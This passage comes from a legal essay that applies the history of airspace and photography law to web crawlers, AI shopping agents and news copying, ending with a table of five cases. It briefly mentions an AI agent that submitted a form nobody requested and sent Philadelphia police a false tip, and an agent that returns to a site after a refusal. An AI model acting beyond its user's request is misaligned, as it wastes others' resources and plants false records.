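Their other example, photography, shows when old law does apply. In 1866 a court held that a statute protecting any "print or engraving" did not cover photographs, which are made with light instead of pressure. Later that year another court held that someone who photographed a copyrighted engraving had made an unlawful "copy". Abramowicz and Duffy approve of both rulings because Congress had written "print" with particular techniques in mind, while "copy" was meant to cover any method.

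The distinction works well for the CFAA. Congress wrote about gaining "access" to a computer before software could shop on a user's instructions, and when the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity, it was cautious in much the way Abramowicz and Duffy recommend. The distinction is less helpful to AI companies that copy articles, because a crawler that saves a page has plainly made a copy. Abramowicz and Duffy write in their introduction that their approach counsels against holding developers liable for training on internet data, but they say in a footnote that they are not addressing whether such training infringes copyright.

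Abramowicz and Duffy concede that the approach is generally a "one-way ratchet" against regulation, which is its main weakness. When a site owner sues and the judge declines to apply the old law, the crawler's operator wins. The owner then has to persuade Congress to act against an industry that has grown up without paying her. Abramowicz and Duffy answer that Congress has eventually legislated on major technologies, and cite radio and the internet. But Congress has used the word "authorization" in computer crime law since 1984 without defining it. Skorup, in *The Growing Legal Controversy About Drone Trespass*, says federal lawmakers have avoided the drone question for years while deliveries became routine.

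Judges who decide disputes one at a time can rule narrowly. Each case concerns what one company did to one owner, and a later judge can distinguish it if the facts differ. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, notes that because the Restatement is not a statute, case law can evolve by analogy as drone incidents occur. A judge can also recognize a right without letting its owner stop a technology, as the Massachusetts court did for low flights in 1930.

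Early flight is better evidence for this method than Abramowicz and Duffy's account suggests. They rely mainly on Blackstone's text, but judges in the 1930s still applied the old law to low flights, and one court forbade an airport to operate on its chosen site. Aviation kept growing, but judges could be strict near the ground because legislatures had already allowed flight higher up.

The method also has drawbacks. American judges in the 1930s reached incompatible answers, so a pilot had to know which state he was over. The same confusion would be worse online, because a website's visitors come from everywhere. Judges are also poorly placed to set numerical limits, such as a maximum rate of requests. Stanford CIS, a center on internet law, argues that people should set limits on drones collectively rather than through individual lawsuits or self-help.

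Legislatures and courts should divide the work for websites, as they did for aviation, rather than leave it all to one of them. A legislature could make fetching public pages lawful by default, set a maximum rate, and decide what legal force a machine-readable refusal has, as the European Union has partly done for copying. Judges could then decide whether a particular visitor had substantially interfered with a site. Until Congress acts, American judges have to do both jobs, and they should be slower to announce a general rule than to compensate an owner who proves a loss.

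### Five visits to a website

The table applies the airspace argument to five cases. It shows where the argument leads, which is not always where American law stands now.

| Case | Benefit | Harm to the owner | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crawler fetches a small site's public pages once a month | Tiny for one site, large over millions | Practically none | High if the owner has said nothing, but a refusal is cheap to check | Lawful, at least until she objects |
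| A crawler makes so many requests that the site slows down | The same pages, only sooner | Lost sales | Low; the crawler could also just slow down | Substantial interference, so she has a remedy |
| A shopping agent returns after a refusal letter | Saves its user time | Perhaps lost advertising | None; the owner has already answered | Unsettled |
| An agent submits a form that nobody asked it to submit | None | Wasted staff time and false records | Low; it could ask its user | No right to do it |
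| A service copies news and answers readers' questions with it | Quick answers | Visits the site had before | Low for large publishers, higher for small ones | No free passage if the copying replaces visits |

The monthly fetch is most like a high flight, and the slow site is most like the Causbys' farm. The operator of the second crawler cannot justify the harm by citing the benefits of crawling in general, because it could have collected the same pages without causing that harm.

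For the shopping agent, the answer depends on which airspace rule a judge borrows. Under the Restatement's test, the letter doesn't matter, and the owner has to prove substantial interference. Under a notice statute like Nevada's for drones, the owner can sue once a visitor returns after being refused. Nevada's approach seems fairer to Ann, who may have a good reason for refusing that she would struggle to prove in court. But applied to Amazon, it would let a dominant store decide how its customers may shop.

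Submitting an unrequested form is more like a landing than an overflight, because it leaves something behind. The uniform state law of 1922 excused landing without consent only when a pilot was forced down, and the agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip faced no emergency. A rule against such submissions would not prevent anything useful, since an agent could still send a form with permission when its user wants it sent.

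The comparison with airspace fits the copied news least well. The site would lose the same readers if the service bought one subscription and never accessed the site's server again. A rule about crossing a boundary would therefore leave most of the harm unaddressed. The publisher's claim should depend on how much of its wording the service took and whether readers still had a reason to visit.
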